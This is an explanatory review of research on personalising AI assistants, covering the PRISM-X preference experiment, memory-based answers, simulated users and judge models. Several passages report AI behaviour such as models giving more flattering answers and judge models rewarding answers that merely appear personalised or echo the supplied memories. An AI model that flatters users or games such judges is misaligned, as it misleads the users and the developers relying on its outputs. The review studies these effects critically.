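Most studies collect several judgements from each person, and these are not independent. Someone who dislikes long answers will vote against a wordy system every time, so their fourth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone new. If each person makes k judgements, and any two by the same person have a correlation of ρ, statisticians divide the total number of judgements by the design effect:

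design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

If 500 people judge four trials each, and the correlation between trials by the same person is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. The 2,000 trials then carry as much information as 1,250 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 26% larger than it would be without the correlation. As in the tests on unseen users, adding people helps more than adding trials. Ten times as many trials from the same 500 people would carry only as much information as about 2,270 independent ones.

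PReF's 95% interval runs from 57.4% to 76.6%, about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 choices were independent. If the extra width comes from differences between people, choices by the same person have a correlation of about 0.25, and the 420 choices give only about as much information as 90 independent ones.

*FSPO* reports a p-value of about six in a billion from a binomial test, which assumes that all judgements are independent. The true evidence is weaker, but the conclusion holds even in the worst case, where each participant's judgements are all the same. There would then be only 50 independent judgements, and 34 or more wins out of 50 would still happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

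The storyboard result is less certain. If the correlation between choices by the same participant is 0.2, which is only a guess, the 340 choices carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. The 95% interval around 62% then runs from about 53% to 71%. Xuan and colleagues took the more cautious approach of counting each participant once, and calculated that a study of this size could reliably detect a true rate of about 74%.

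Judgements also cluster by question. The storyboard study used 40 pairs of responses, and a few pairs with one obviously bad response could raise the win rate for everybody. A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of clustering at once. In a simple version, the probability P that a person prefers the personal answer to a question follows

ln[P / (1 − P)] = μ + u(person) + v(question)

where μ is the overall advantage of the personal system, and u and v are the amounts by which each person and each question depart from it. The model assumes that these departures follow bell curves and estimates how wide the curves are. It can include the position of the answers on the screen, and it copes with people who made different numbers of judgements. It also pulls estimates based on little data towards the average, so it doesn't conclude from three wins out of three that someone will always prefer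 the personal system.

For individual fit, the variation between people can matter as much as the average. Suppose μ is 0.7 and the departures between people have a standard deviation of 1. On a typical question, a typical person prefers the personal system 67% of the time, but about 24% of people have a departure below −0.7, so they prefer the baseline more often than not. A study that reported only the average would miss them. Estimating their share well takes many people and a fair number of judgements from each, because 15 judgements measure one person's win rate only to within about 24 percentage points either way.

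## Do people prefer the model fitted to them?

Of the user studies described so far, only PRISM-X had people compare a model fitted to them with a shared model trained on the same data. The difference between the two was small.

### The PRISM-X experiment

In September 2025, 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants came back to test four assistants. They had been born in 52 countries. Kirk and colleagues built all four assistants on Meta's Llama 3.1 models:

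- The generic model was the eight-billion-parameter version as Meta released it, which had already had general preference training.
- The shared model was the same model after DPO training on the pooled choices that PRISM participants made in 2023.
- The personal model had P-DPO training on the same choices, which adds a user embedding for each participant.
- The prompted model had no extra training, but its instructions contained information about the participant. Each participant got either the eight-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version at random, with either demographic details alone or those details plus a written profile.

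The personal model therefore also learned from everybody's choices. The embedding was the only part specific to one participant.

Each participant completed four trials. Three used the topics of the 2023 study (anything they liked, their values and something controversial), and the fourth was about their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, the participant wrote one opening message and saw the four assistants' answers side by side. They picked the answer they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to all four in parallel for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The assistants had neutral labels such as "Model A", and their positions on the screen changed at random.

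Participants also bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each assistant. According to the instructions, the researchers would draw one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid covered the cost of running it would get it at cost price. Under these rules, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the subscription is worth to them. The researchers explained only at the end that they couldn't supply the subscriptions.

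### What participants preferred

After seeing the first answers, participants chose the personal model in 31.8% of trials, the shared model in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. If the assistants had been equally good, each would have been chosen in about 25% of trials. The table compares the other three assistants with the generic model on each measure, and most rows are adjusted for technical errors.

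| Compared with the generic model | Personal | Shared | Prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often chosen on the first answer | 1.46 times | 1.31 times | 0.80 times |
| How often ranked best after the conversation | 1.70 times | 1.60 times | 0.80 times |
| Share of rankings in which it came higher | 59% | 58% | 43% |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Weekly bid | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 |

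The order is the same on every measure. Different measures of a participant's preference in the same trial had the same favourite 65% of the time on average, so the measures agree more closely in the table than they do for individuals. Participants' behaviour also weakly favoured the personal model. They wrote to it first 1.14 times as often as to the generic one, and sent it about 13 more characters per conversation.

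Most of the personal model's advantage over the generic model came from training on people's choices in general. The shared model, which did not distinguish between participants, achieved three quarters of the personal model's lead in the ratings.

This affects how to read studies without a shared model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* calls its 67% win rate over GPT-4o notable partly because GPT-4o was already aligned with general human preferences. But the generic model in PRISM-X had also been trained that way, and further training on pooled choices still produced a model that ranked above it 58% of the time.

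### How large is the step from shared to personal?

Participants rated the personal model 1.46 points higher than the shared model on average, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. This is a very small difference, since one person's ratings of different conversations typically vary by about 22 points. Participants ranked the personal model above the shared one 51% of the time, and their bids for the two differed by about ten cents. On the first answer, about 53% of participants who picked one of the two models picked the personal one. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in ratings is statistically significant.

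Even the difference in ratings depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the shared model failed more often than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this in their main analysis and reported several alternatives, which readers can use to calculate the gap between the personal and shared models.

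| Treatment of errors | Personal model's lead in rating |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 4.0 points |
| Adjust for them (main analysis) | 1.5 points |
| Leave out conversations with an error | 0.9 points |
| Leave out trials with an error | 0.7 points |
| Leave out participants who saw an error | 0.4 points |

The last three have margins of error of around 1.4 points, so none is clearly different from zero. The main analysis assumes that an error takes the same number of points off every assistant, but when the researchers analysed the prompted model alone, a first-turn error took off only 36. If errors lowered the shared model's result by more than the average penalty, the adjustment was too small for it and overstated the personal model's lead. Both fine-tuned models lead the generic one under every treatment.

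The first choice is less vulnerable to this problem, because the 31.8% and 28.5% come only from trials in which all four assistants answered without an error. It is probably the best evidence that the personal model had any lead.

The personal model's lead over the shared one also varied by topic. In the adjusted ratings, it was 2.7 points on controversial subjects, 1.8 on values and 1.6 on emotional wellbeing. When participants could talk about anything, the personal model was 0.3 points behind. This pattern would make sense if people differ most on contested questions, but the differences between topics are small enough to be due to chance.

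### What happens after controlling for length

All four assistants were instructed to answer in about 50 words, but the two fine-tuned models wrote longer first answers, averaging 355 characters against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. People tended to choose longer answers. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, so the 49-character difference alone would predict that people chose the fine-tuned models about 1.25 times as often as the generic model.

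Kirk and colleagues repeated their analyses with length as an additional input, so they in effect compared answers or conversations of the same length.

| Compared with the generic model | Personal, before → after | Shared, before → after | Prompted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen on the first answer | 1.46 → 1.14 times | 1.31 → 1.02 times | 0.80 → 0.98 times |
| Ranked best | 1.70 → 1.19 times | 1.60 → 1.19 times | 0.80 → 1.00 times |
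| Rating | +5.8 → +3.3 | +4.3 → +2.5 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

Length accounts for nearly all of the shared model's advantage on the first answer and for about two thirds of the personal model's. It also accounts for the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings, but not for all of its lower rating.

Kirk and colleagues note that the personal model keeps a significant advantage on all three measures after accounting for answer length, and take this as a sign that individual personalisation helps in ways other than making answers longer. But that advantage is over the generic model, and the shared model also keeps a significant advantage over the generic model in the rankings and ratings. The relevant comparison for individual fit is between the personal and shared models. Their results become identical in the rankings, and the gap between them halves to 0.7 points in the ratings. The gap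 is unchanged only on the first answer, where the personal model is chosen about 1.12 times as often as the shared one with or without the length adjustment. This is as expected, since the two models' first answers were about equally long.

The length adjustment is most trustworthy for the first answer, because its length was fixed before the participant reacted to it. Later, people may write more to an assistant they like and get longer replies, so controlling for the length of the whole conversation could remove some of the real effect. Length was also not randomized, and a longer answer may be better because it contains more. Fine-tuned answers were also more specific to the user's situation and tended to be more flattering, and people favored both traits even at equal length.

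### Does the remaining lead come from individual fit?

The personal and shared models had the same starting model, training data and general settings, but they differed in more than whether they could tell users apart. The personal model had ten extra learned tokens in front of every prompt, built from shared parameters trained on everyone's choices. Such tokens can improve answers for everyone, much as a well-chosen instruction can. The personal model's loss also used each choice twice, once with the participant's own embedding and once with the generic one. Participants saw answers from only one trained model of each kind, so part of a one-point difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

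Two controls would separate these effects from individual fit. One is to run the personal model with its generic embedding, which keeps the extra tokens and the training but removes the individual part. The other is to give each participant someone else's embedding. Kirk and colleagues report neither control in the main text or appendices. The experiment therefore estimates the usefulness gap (the gain over a shared model) but not the specificity gap (the loss from using the wrong person's data).

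Participants' own impressions can't fill this gap. Kirk and colleagues asked them how likely it was that each assistant had knowledge of their preferences and was adapted to them. The personal model scored 7.0 points above the generic one, but the shared model, which had no information about any individual, also scored 5.5 points above it. The prompted model, which had the participant's details in its instructions, scored 3.9 points below the generic one. For the first answer, the response people liked most was also the one they rated most personalised in 79.4% of trials. People seem to call an answer personalised when they like it, or to like it for qualities that also make it feel personalised.

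### Two ways to read the small difference

One reading is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that pooling participants' choices produced a bland compromise that suits nobody, even though the participants came from many countries and asked for contradictory things. Eldagla and colleagues' results on recorded PRISM choices also fit this reading, since swapping one user's learned preferences for another's made no real difference.

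The other reading is that people do differ, but the personal model had too little to learn from. A typical PRISM participant had made 19 comparisons over six conversations, and training went through the data only once. Only ten weights in the model were particular to each participant. The answers people compared in 2023 also rarely differed in the values they expressed, which gave many preferences no chance to show up. Almost two years then passed before the test. The delay affected the shared model too, but tastes that most people share may be more stable than one person's departures from them, in which case the delay hurt the personal model more.

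The experiment with artificial preferences added to PRISM counts somewhat against this second reading. A different method recovered those preferences with 15 pairs per user, so strong and consistent differences between people should be learnable from data of this size, though weaker or more complicated ones might not be. Scoring the two fine-tuned models on choices held back from 2023 would rule out the two-year delay as the main explanation if the embeddings predicted those choices no better than the shared model did.

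Kirk and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that individual taste matters but the shared model already infers part of it from the prompt. If participants returned with the same interests and writing style, their messages would have contained much of the information that an embedding could add.

PRISM-X is good evidence that this method, given this amount of data, added little to pooled training. The study had over 500 people, enough to rule out a gain of more than about three points in average rating. It is much weaker evidence about how much a better method, or a hundred choices per person, could help.

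### Why did the prompted model do so badly?

The prompted model came last even though its instructions included the participant's details. Much of its low rating seems to come from the larger version. Participants who got the 70-billion-parameter version rated it six points lower, on average, than others rated the eight-billion version. Including a full profile in the instructions instead of only demographics changed ratings by less than a point.

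The eight-billion-parameter model with user information averaged about 58 points, close to the generic model's 59. This is the cleanest comparison because the only intended difference is the information in the instructions. It suggests that the information made little difference to the ratings. The 70-billion-parameter model had no version without user information, so its low ratings could come from the model itself, its shorter answers or poor use of the profile.

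Kirk and colleagues warn against applying the result to leading chatbots, because both models were small by the standards of the time and nobody had optimised the prompts. Their conclusion about efficiency is better supported, since the personal model's embedding used ten tokens, while the written descriptions used 17 to 58 times as many and did no better.

### Which methods do people accept?

After the trials, participants read short descriptions of six ways to personalise an assistant. They rated each from 0 to 100 for how useful it would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. The three ratings were closely related, so Kirk and colleagues averaged them.

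| The assistant learns from | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| The full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions seen through a camera | 36 |

People clearly preferred methods in which they actively supply the information. In the middle group, chat history had the most uneven scores, at about 71 for usefulness but 58 for control. These scores reflect opinions about one-sentence descriptions, and participants had just spent most of an hour rating answers, which may have made rating seem a more normal method. The scores also don't measure how well each method works. People found demographic prompts fairly acceptable, for example, but the prompts did little for them in the experiment.

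### Answers that use a person's memories

Commercial chatbots mostly personalise their answers with stored information about the user, including facts as well as tastes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people prefer answers that use such information, and its models were much stronger than those in PRISM-X.

Participants ran a long prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts, which produced a profile and a list of their recent queries. They checked the profile and added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers retrieved the nine most similar memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write two answers, one with the memories and one without. The participant whose query it was then compared the answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. After removing careless or incomplete responses, the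 researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people.

They also varied the instructions for using memories. Conservative instructions allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. Ordinary instructions called for memories wherever they were relevant. Aggressive instructions told the model to look for connections to the user's life and mention them explicitly.

| Instructions | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | Difference | About the same |
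| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 43.3% | 40.6% | +2.7 points | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 41.9% | −3.2 points | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 49.3% | −14.7 points | 16.2% |

If the judgments were split evenly among the three styles, each difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points, or more after accounting for several judgments coming from the same person. The conservative and ordinary results are therefore consistent with no preference. The aggressive result is stronger evidence that people dislike having their personal details worked into every answer.

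Two of the published examples suggest that memories help more when they supply something missing from the question than when they add a detail to a question that already has a good general answer. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Without memories, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant. With memories, it worked out that the person meant a film trilogy and suggested one film per night, and the person slightly preferred this answer. Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The assistant with memories scheduled the work for noon because the person is most productive then. The person much preferred the answer without memories, which set out a fuller plan with a rehearsal and a final check.

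The choice of model seemed to matter more than the instructions. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories when Claude wrote it (48.1% to 36.5%) and when GPT-5.2 did (44.1% to 34.9%), but they preferred Gemini's answer without memories (59.5% to 30.7%). These figures need some caution because no weighted average of the three models gives the overall result for ordinary instructions. Any mix with 38.7% for memories could have at most about 16.5% ties, but the overall figure is 19.4%, so the breakdown must come from a somewhat different set of judgments.

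The percentages also don't describe everyday use. From 100 candidate queries per person, the researchers selected the 15 pairs in which memories changed the answer most. On ordinary queries, the two answers would differ less and ties would be more common. Participants also knew that the answers differed in how they used memory. The answers weren't labeled, but participants could recognize one that used their memories if it mentioned their trip or working hours. No one saw an answer based on somebody else's memories, so this study too measures usefulness and not specificity.

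*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for personalised answers from several recent models. Human raters judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic answer to the same question, though this includes ties, so it doesn't mean that raters usually preferred the generic answer. Personalisation improved the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly on average, and it made the answers of the open models Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

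### Can a model predict when memories will help?

An assistant could use predictions of these preferences to decide when to leave a memory out. The memory study tested several predictors on 291 pairs of answers where the participant had called one "much better", because people often gave a different judgment when asked again about slighter preferences.

Existing automatic judges did poorly. GPT-5.2, given the query, the memories and both answers, was right 58.1% of the time, and 59.6% when it also had written criteria. Always picking the answer without memories would have scored 55.0%. Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model, scored 52.9% with the memories in its input and 58.8% without them.

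The judges also favoured personalised answers more than people did. On these pairs, people preferred the answer with memories 45.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2 picked it 67.2% of the time and Skywork 81.1%. When the researchers hid the memories from Skywork, its figure dropped to 19.6%. Skywork seems to have rewarded answers for matching the memories it was given, whether or not the match helped the person. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* likewise found that language models rate personalised answers more highly than people do. A developer who relied on such judges would conclude that personalisation was working even when users were indifferent to it or disliked it.

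The researchers then trained their own predictor. They used a language model to propose reasons for examples of people's choices, then merged those reasons into 12 features. Some describe the answers, such as length and number of headings. Three concern memory, for example whether the memories are relevant to the query and whether the answer assumes more about the person than the memories justify. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the weighted-sum methods, gives each feature a weight. For every test, both the features and the weights came from other participants' choices.

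| Accuracy on "much better" choices | All pairs | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 judge with written criteria | 59.6% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Memory features only | 62.5% | 55.5% | 65.4% | 71.1% |
| Answer features only | 67.0% | 60.0% | 71.3% | 77.8% |
| All 12 features | 72.8% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| The more common choice for each generator | 64.3% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 75.6% |

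The last row is a stricter baseline than the 55.0%. The published rates imply that people mostly preferred answers with memories when Claude or GPT-5.2 wrote them and answers without memories when Gemini did. A rule based only on the generator's name would have been right on 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64.3%, though this rule was chosen after the results were known. The full predictor was right on 212, so its advantage is closer to 9 points than to 18. The features of the answers alone improve on the generator rule by less than three points.

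The memory features seem to contribute. Adding them to the answer features raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and accuracy rose for all three generators. But the two largest weights were on headings and length. People were more likely to prefer the answer with memories when it was longer or had more headings than the other answer. The PRISM-X participants also favoured longer text. The predictor was more accurate when it was more confident, reaching 88.8% on the most confident quarter of pairs.

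The 72.8% is evidence about people in general, even though every pair involved somebody's own memories. The regression uses the same weights for everyone. It can account for a memory being relevant to one person's question and not to another's, but not for one person enjoying reminders of their habits while another finds them intrusive. Its success with new participants means that people share views about when an assistant should bring up what it knows. The study didn't fit separate weights to each participant, and with about nine usable judgments per person, it would have had little data to do so.

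## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

The memory study had 87 participants but only about nine usable judgements from each. Most research on personalisation avoids recruiting people by using simulated users, which are language models or scoring rules that supply preferences in their place. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used simulated users and 17 used language models as judges, but only two ran studies with real users.

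The most obvious reason to simulate users is cost. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), simulated preferences cost $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of what human preferences would have cost. Simulation also helps with privacy, since researchers often can't publish real people's posts and histories. A simulated user can also make as many choices as a method needs and judge later systems by the same standard as earlier ones.

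### What a simulated user assumes

The simplest simulated users follow fixed rules, such as always preferring the shorter answer. The six users in P-SOUPS work this way, as do Barreto and colleagues' users with 13 likes and dislikes. Such users never contradict themselves, and their designers decide exactly how much they disagree with one another.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted tastes that are harder to describe, so they built users from existing reward models. Each user scores an answer with a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, and drawing new weights creates a new user. These users are perfectly consistent too. One setting controls how much they disagree. At low values, nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, so the users cluster into about ten types. Raising it makes the users' weights, and therefore their tastes, more similar.

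The third approach is to give a language model a description of a person and ask which answer that person would prefer. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) created 1,586 such descriptions by adding personality traits, values and quirks to US census records. Researchers don't directly set how consistent these users are or how much they disagree, because both depend on how the language model responds to the descriptions, and it may respond too little. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 500 personas and had it choose among eight good answers to each prompt, a majority of personas preferred the same answer for close to 90% of prompts. For the users made from weighted reward models, this happened for about half of prompts.

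More disagreement isn't necessarily more realistic, and no people chose among those eight answers. Zollo and colleagues did compare their simulated users' answers to opinion surveys with Americans' answers, and the simulated users' spread of opinion was closer to the public's than that of any language model in an earlier study. But a simulated population can have the right spread of opinion even if none of its members matches a real person.

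*AlpacaFarm* uses 13 simulated annotators and, unusually, reverses 25% of their preferences at random to make them inconsistent. Otherwise consistent annotators would then repeat a choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far from the 68% in the three-day retest of real people. However, the reversals are equally likely on easy and close choices, while real people are probably less consistent on close ones.

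### A double for each PRISM-X participant

Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment a second time with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions contained the participant's demographics, their statement of how an AI should behave and their description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with all four assistants and then ranked them. The researchers compared GPT-4o's rankings with the participants' rankings in 1,855 trials.

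They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely GPT-4o's ranking matched each participant's. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose a participant ranks the four assistants in the order personal, shared, generic, prompted, while GPT-4o's order is shared, generic, personal, prompted. Two of the six pairs are in opposite orders (personal and shared, personal and generic) and the other four are in the same order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

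To measure how well the simulated rankings matched the human ones overall, the researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model to each set separately. This model extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings and gives each assistant one score. The researchers then correlated the two sets of scores.

| | GPT-4o ranks the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | Guessing | Same ranking for everyone (estimate) |
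| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of overall scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | | |
| Average tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Same favourite as the participant | 40.1% | 32.3% | 25% | 33% |

The match is almost perfect overall, but for individuals it is far below the 0.57 and 68.8% that participants reached when they expressed their preferences in two ways.

The last column is a rough estimate, based on the published human results, of how well a simulator would do if it ignored the profiles and gave every participant the most common overall ranking: personal, shared, generic, prompted. (The paper's main results cover four of the six pairs, and the other two are calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.) By this estimate, when GPT-4o held its own conversations, it matched individuals no better than the common ranking did. A real simulator wouldn't have the human results to copy, but it could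 still score above guessing without any information about the individual.

Reading the real conversations gave a better match, at least for the favourite. But those conversations included the participants' own replies, which may have shown which assistant was pleasing or annoying them, so GPT-4o didn't necessarily infer their tastes from their profiles.

### How can the averages be right when the individuals are wrong?

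Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer B. A simulator that randomly assigns A to 60 of them and B to the other 40 gets the totals exactly right. But it matches a given person's preference with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, which is hardly better than a coin flip.

Errors unrelated to the assistants also cancel out in the totals. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever assistant came first in its input. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant best in 44.9% of trials and the last assistant best in 7.2%. When it read the real conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. Participants only mildly favoured the last position, ranking that assistant best in 28.6% of trials. Because the researchers shuffled the positions, each assistant benefited about equally often and the overall scores stayed accurate, but many individual rankings were wrong.

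The totals may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether preference training improved an assistant in general. They are less useful for deciding whether an assistant fits individual users, which depends on the small gap between the personal and shared models. GPT-4o ranked the shared model above the personal one when it judged the real conversations, but reversed that order when it judged conversations it had held itself. This reversal barely changes a correlation across four assistants, because most of the variation comes from the larger gap between the two fine-tuned models and the other two.

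### Simulated users talk differently

Simulated participants tended to bring up ongoing policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Real participants were almost the only ones to raise some subjects, including abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated participants also resembled one another far more than real ones did, most of all on the subject of their emotional wellbeing.

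Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Average score for users' messages | Real | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery and ready agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Disclosing personal values and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |

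These differences also affect the assistant under test, whose answers to simulated users were more flattering, more specific and more opinionated than its answers to people. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant's next answer tended to be more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, it tended to be less flattering. A developer who used simulated users to check for runaway flattery could therefore miss it.

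Some biases did carry over. Longer answers appealed to simulated and real users about equally, as did flattering and specific ones.

### Can a language model judge for someone else?

Before PRISM-X, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested the simpler task of predicting a person's choice from a profile. Given nine demographic details, GPT-4 correctly predicted 72.8% of choices on PRISM. This is well above the scores in the fifties on PersonalRewardBench, which excludes pairs that were easy to predict. GPT-4's accuracy was 63.5% on two-way survey questions and 59.1% when it had to pick which of two reactions to a news article a person had written.

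The PRISM figure is weak evidence of how well the profile describes the person. When the researchers cut the profile down to the participant's religion, accuracy stayed at about 73%. They explain that one of the two answers was often so much better that the profile didn't matter. On the survey questions, where neither answer is better in general, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%.

GPT-4 also stated its certainty from 1 to 100. On PRISM, it was right 90.8% of the time when its certainty was high, but that covered only about 12% of choices. The paper recommends relying on such cases when no first-hand judgements are available. But when given only a user's religion, GPT-4 still reported high certainty for 92 choices, compared with 120 for the full profile, and was right on about 88% of those 92. High certainty on PRISM therefore seems to mark pairs in which most people would prefer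 the same answer. Keeping only those pairs would raise a judge's accuracy but remove the cases where a personal model could help.

People do about as well as GPT-4 at this task. Crowd workers read the profiles of 300 survey respondents and guessed their answers, with three workers per case. The majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time.

This result matters for later papers that check a judge against outside annotators. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a language model agreed with the majority of annotators 90% of the time about which answer suited a profile better. Ma and colleagues report 97.5% agreement when a model and human annotators both score answers against a written rubric. In *PERSONA*, 80 people acted out 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs. This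 agreement shows that the model and the annotators read a description in the same way. None of these checks included the judgments of the person described, and the personas in *PERSONA* were invented.

A judge model can also give high personalisation scores to answers that only seem personalised. In a test described in *APM* (2026), telling a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, raised a judge model's personalisation score by 369%. The paper's remedy uses fixed rules. For each quality of style, such as warmth, a simulated user is equally likely to want it or its opposite. If the judge gives an answer 8 out of 10 for warmth, the answer scores 8 for a user who wants warmth and 3 for one who doesn't, which averages 5.5. An assistant that ignores the user averages 5.5 whatever the judge's biases, so only real adaptation can raise the score.

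Balepur and colleagues compared automatic and human judgements of a tool that infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. Given the profiles of synthetic researchers, a judge model picked tailored suggestions over generic ones 91–95% of the time. In a pilot, five real researchers liked both kinds of suggestion about equally often, although all five preferred the tailored reports.

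In the main study, 21 researchers were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. They complained, among other things, that profiles overstated what they knew and that suggestions were too narrow. The automatic measures had missed all nine of the most common problems. Four language models then predicted whether a user had been satisfied. The test had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so answering "satisfied" every time would be right two thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better than that. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or a specially trained judge might do better.

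### Simulators trained on human behaviour

Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a common but fairly simple method, putting a written profile in the prompt of GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time their paper appeared. Their results don't show how good a simulator can get. Newer simulators learn from what people have written or chosen.

General-purpose assistants may be a poor starting point for simulating users, because their training makes them helpful and agreeable. *OdysSim* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained on human behaviour. In customer-service conversations, its reactions scored 93.2 for similarity to real users' reactions, compared with 93.5 for real users themselves. Much larger assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the weakest simulators. However, a simulator can score well by behaving like a typical customer, without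 matching any particular one.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closer to simulating particular people in *HumanLM*. They collected 216,000 comments, reviews, emails and other messages by 26,000 people, and trained a model to predict a person's stance, emotions, goals and similar states in a new situation before writing the response. During training, another language model rewarded predictions consistent with what the person had written. Models trained to copy the person's wording did less well, picking up the person's tone but often taking the opposite stance.

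On new material, the simulated responses scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of the real ones, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model and 10.4 for the best alternative. The improvement is clear, but the simulated responses still missed most of what people said.

The researchers also ran a live test in which 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post, then rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own. *HumanLM*'s reply was the most similar for 41.4% of them, compared with the third expected if all three models were equally good. Its replies averaged 6.5 out of 10 for similarity. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of people who called its reply mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs. None of the three replies was generated from another participant's profile, so the similarity could partly reflect what most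 people would say about the post.

Writing a reply similar to a real user's is also a different task from predicting which answer that user will prefer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to testing preference by checking whether simulated users criticise an assistant at the points where real users did.

He and colleagues predicted individual preferences directly, using each annotator's earlier judgements as examples. Adding the annotator's spoken reasons helped most. With eight such examples, their recommended model was right 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. In the roughly one-fifth of cases where an annotator departed from the majority, accuracy averaged 36–37% across all models and types of example. The researchers point out that a prediction based on the majority would get all of these cases wrong. But random guessing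 among the three options would get a third of them right, so the models captured little of what set a person apart.

### Where simulated users are useful

Developers know a simulated user's preferences in advance, unlike a real person's. If a method fails to recover a simple rule from a perfectly consistent user's choices, they can look for the fault before recruiting anyone. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as how much tastes differ or how many choices each user makes. Zollo and colleagues compare their dataset to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Methods that got better at the unrealistic task of telling 120 breeds of dog apart also got better at practical tasks. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users are faithful copies of people. Like them, Dong and colleagues accept that an imperfect simulation can help researchers develop better methods.

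*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that PReF needed only five choices from a new simulated user to beat a standard reward model. The researchers then tested it on 28 volunteers.

The comparison with ImageNet holds only if methods rank in roughly the same order with real people as with simulated users. The tests on unseen users give some reason to doubt this, since gains were mostly smaller for real people and some methods lost their lead. For simulated conversations, Kirk and colleagues advise shuffling the order of the answers, starting from current news topics and matching the way real people write.

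## Who is fitted badly, and what else changes as fit improves?

Simulated users also make it easier to see which people a model fits badly when its average accuracy looks good. For example, a model that correctly predicts 85% of the choices of 90 users and 35% of the choices of ten others has an average accuracy of 80%. A model that correctly predicts 78% of each user's choices has a lower average but doesn't fit any of the 100 users badly.

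### Users who disagree with the majority

One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM, User 8, agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A shared model gets worse for this user as it gets better at predicting the majority, and a model that predicted the majority perfectly would be right about User 8 only 33% of the time. Yet User 8 isn't hard to predict, since always picking the answer the majority rejects would be right 67% of the time.

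Dong and colleagues found that the shared model failed to capture User 8's preferences, while a separate model trained only on User 8's choices captured them. The jointly trained model with user embeddings captured them only partly, although its average across all eight users was slightly higher. In joint training, most of the data come from the other seven users, and User 8's embedding has to counteract what the shared parameters learn from them.

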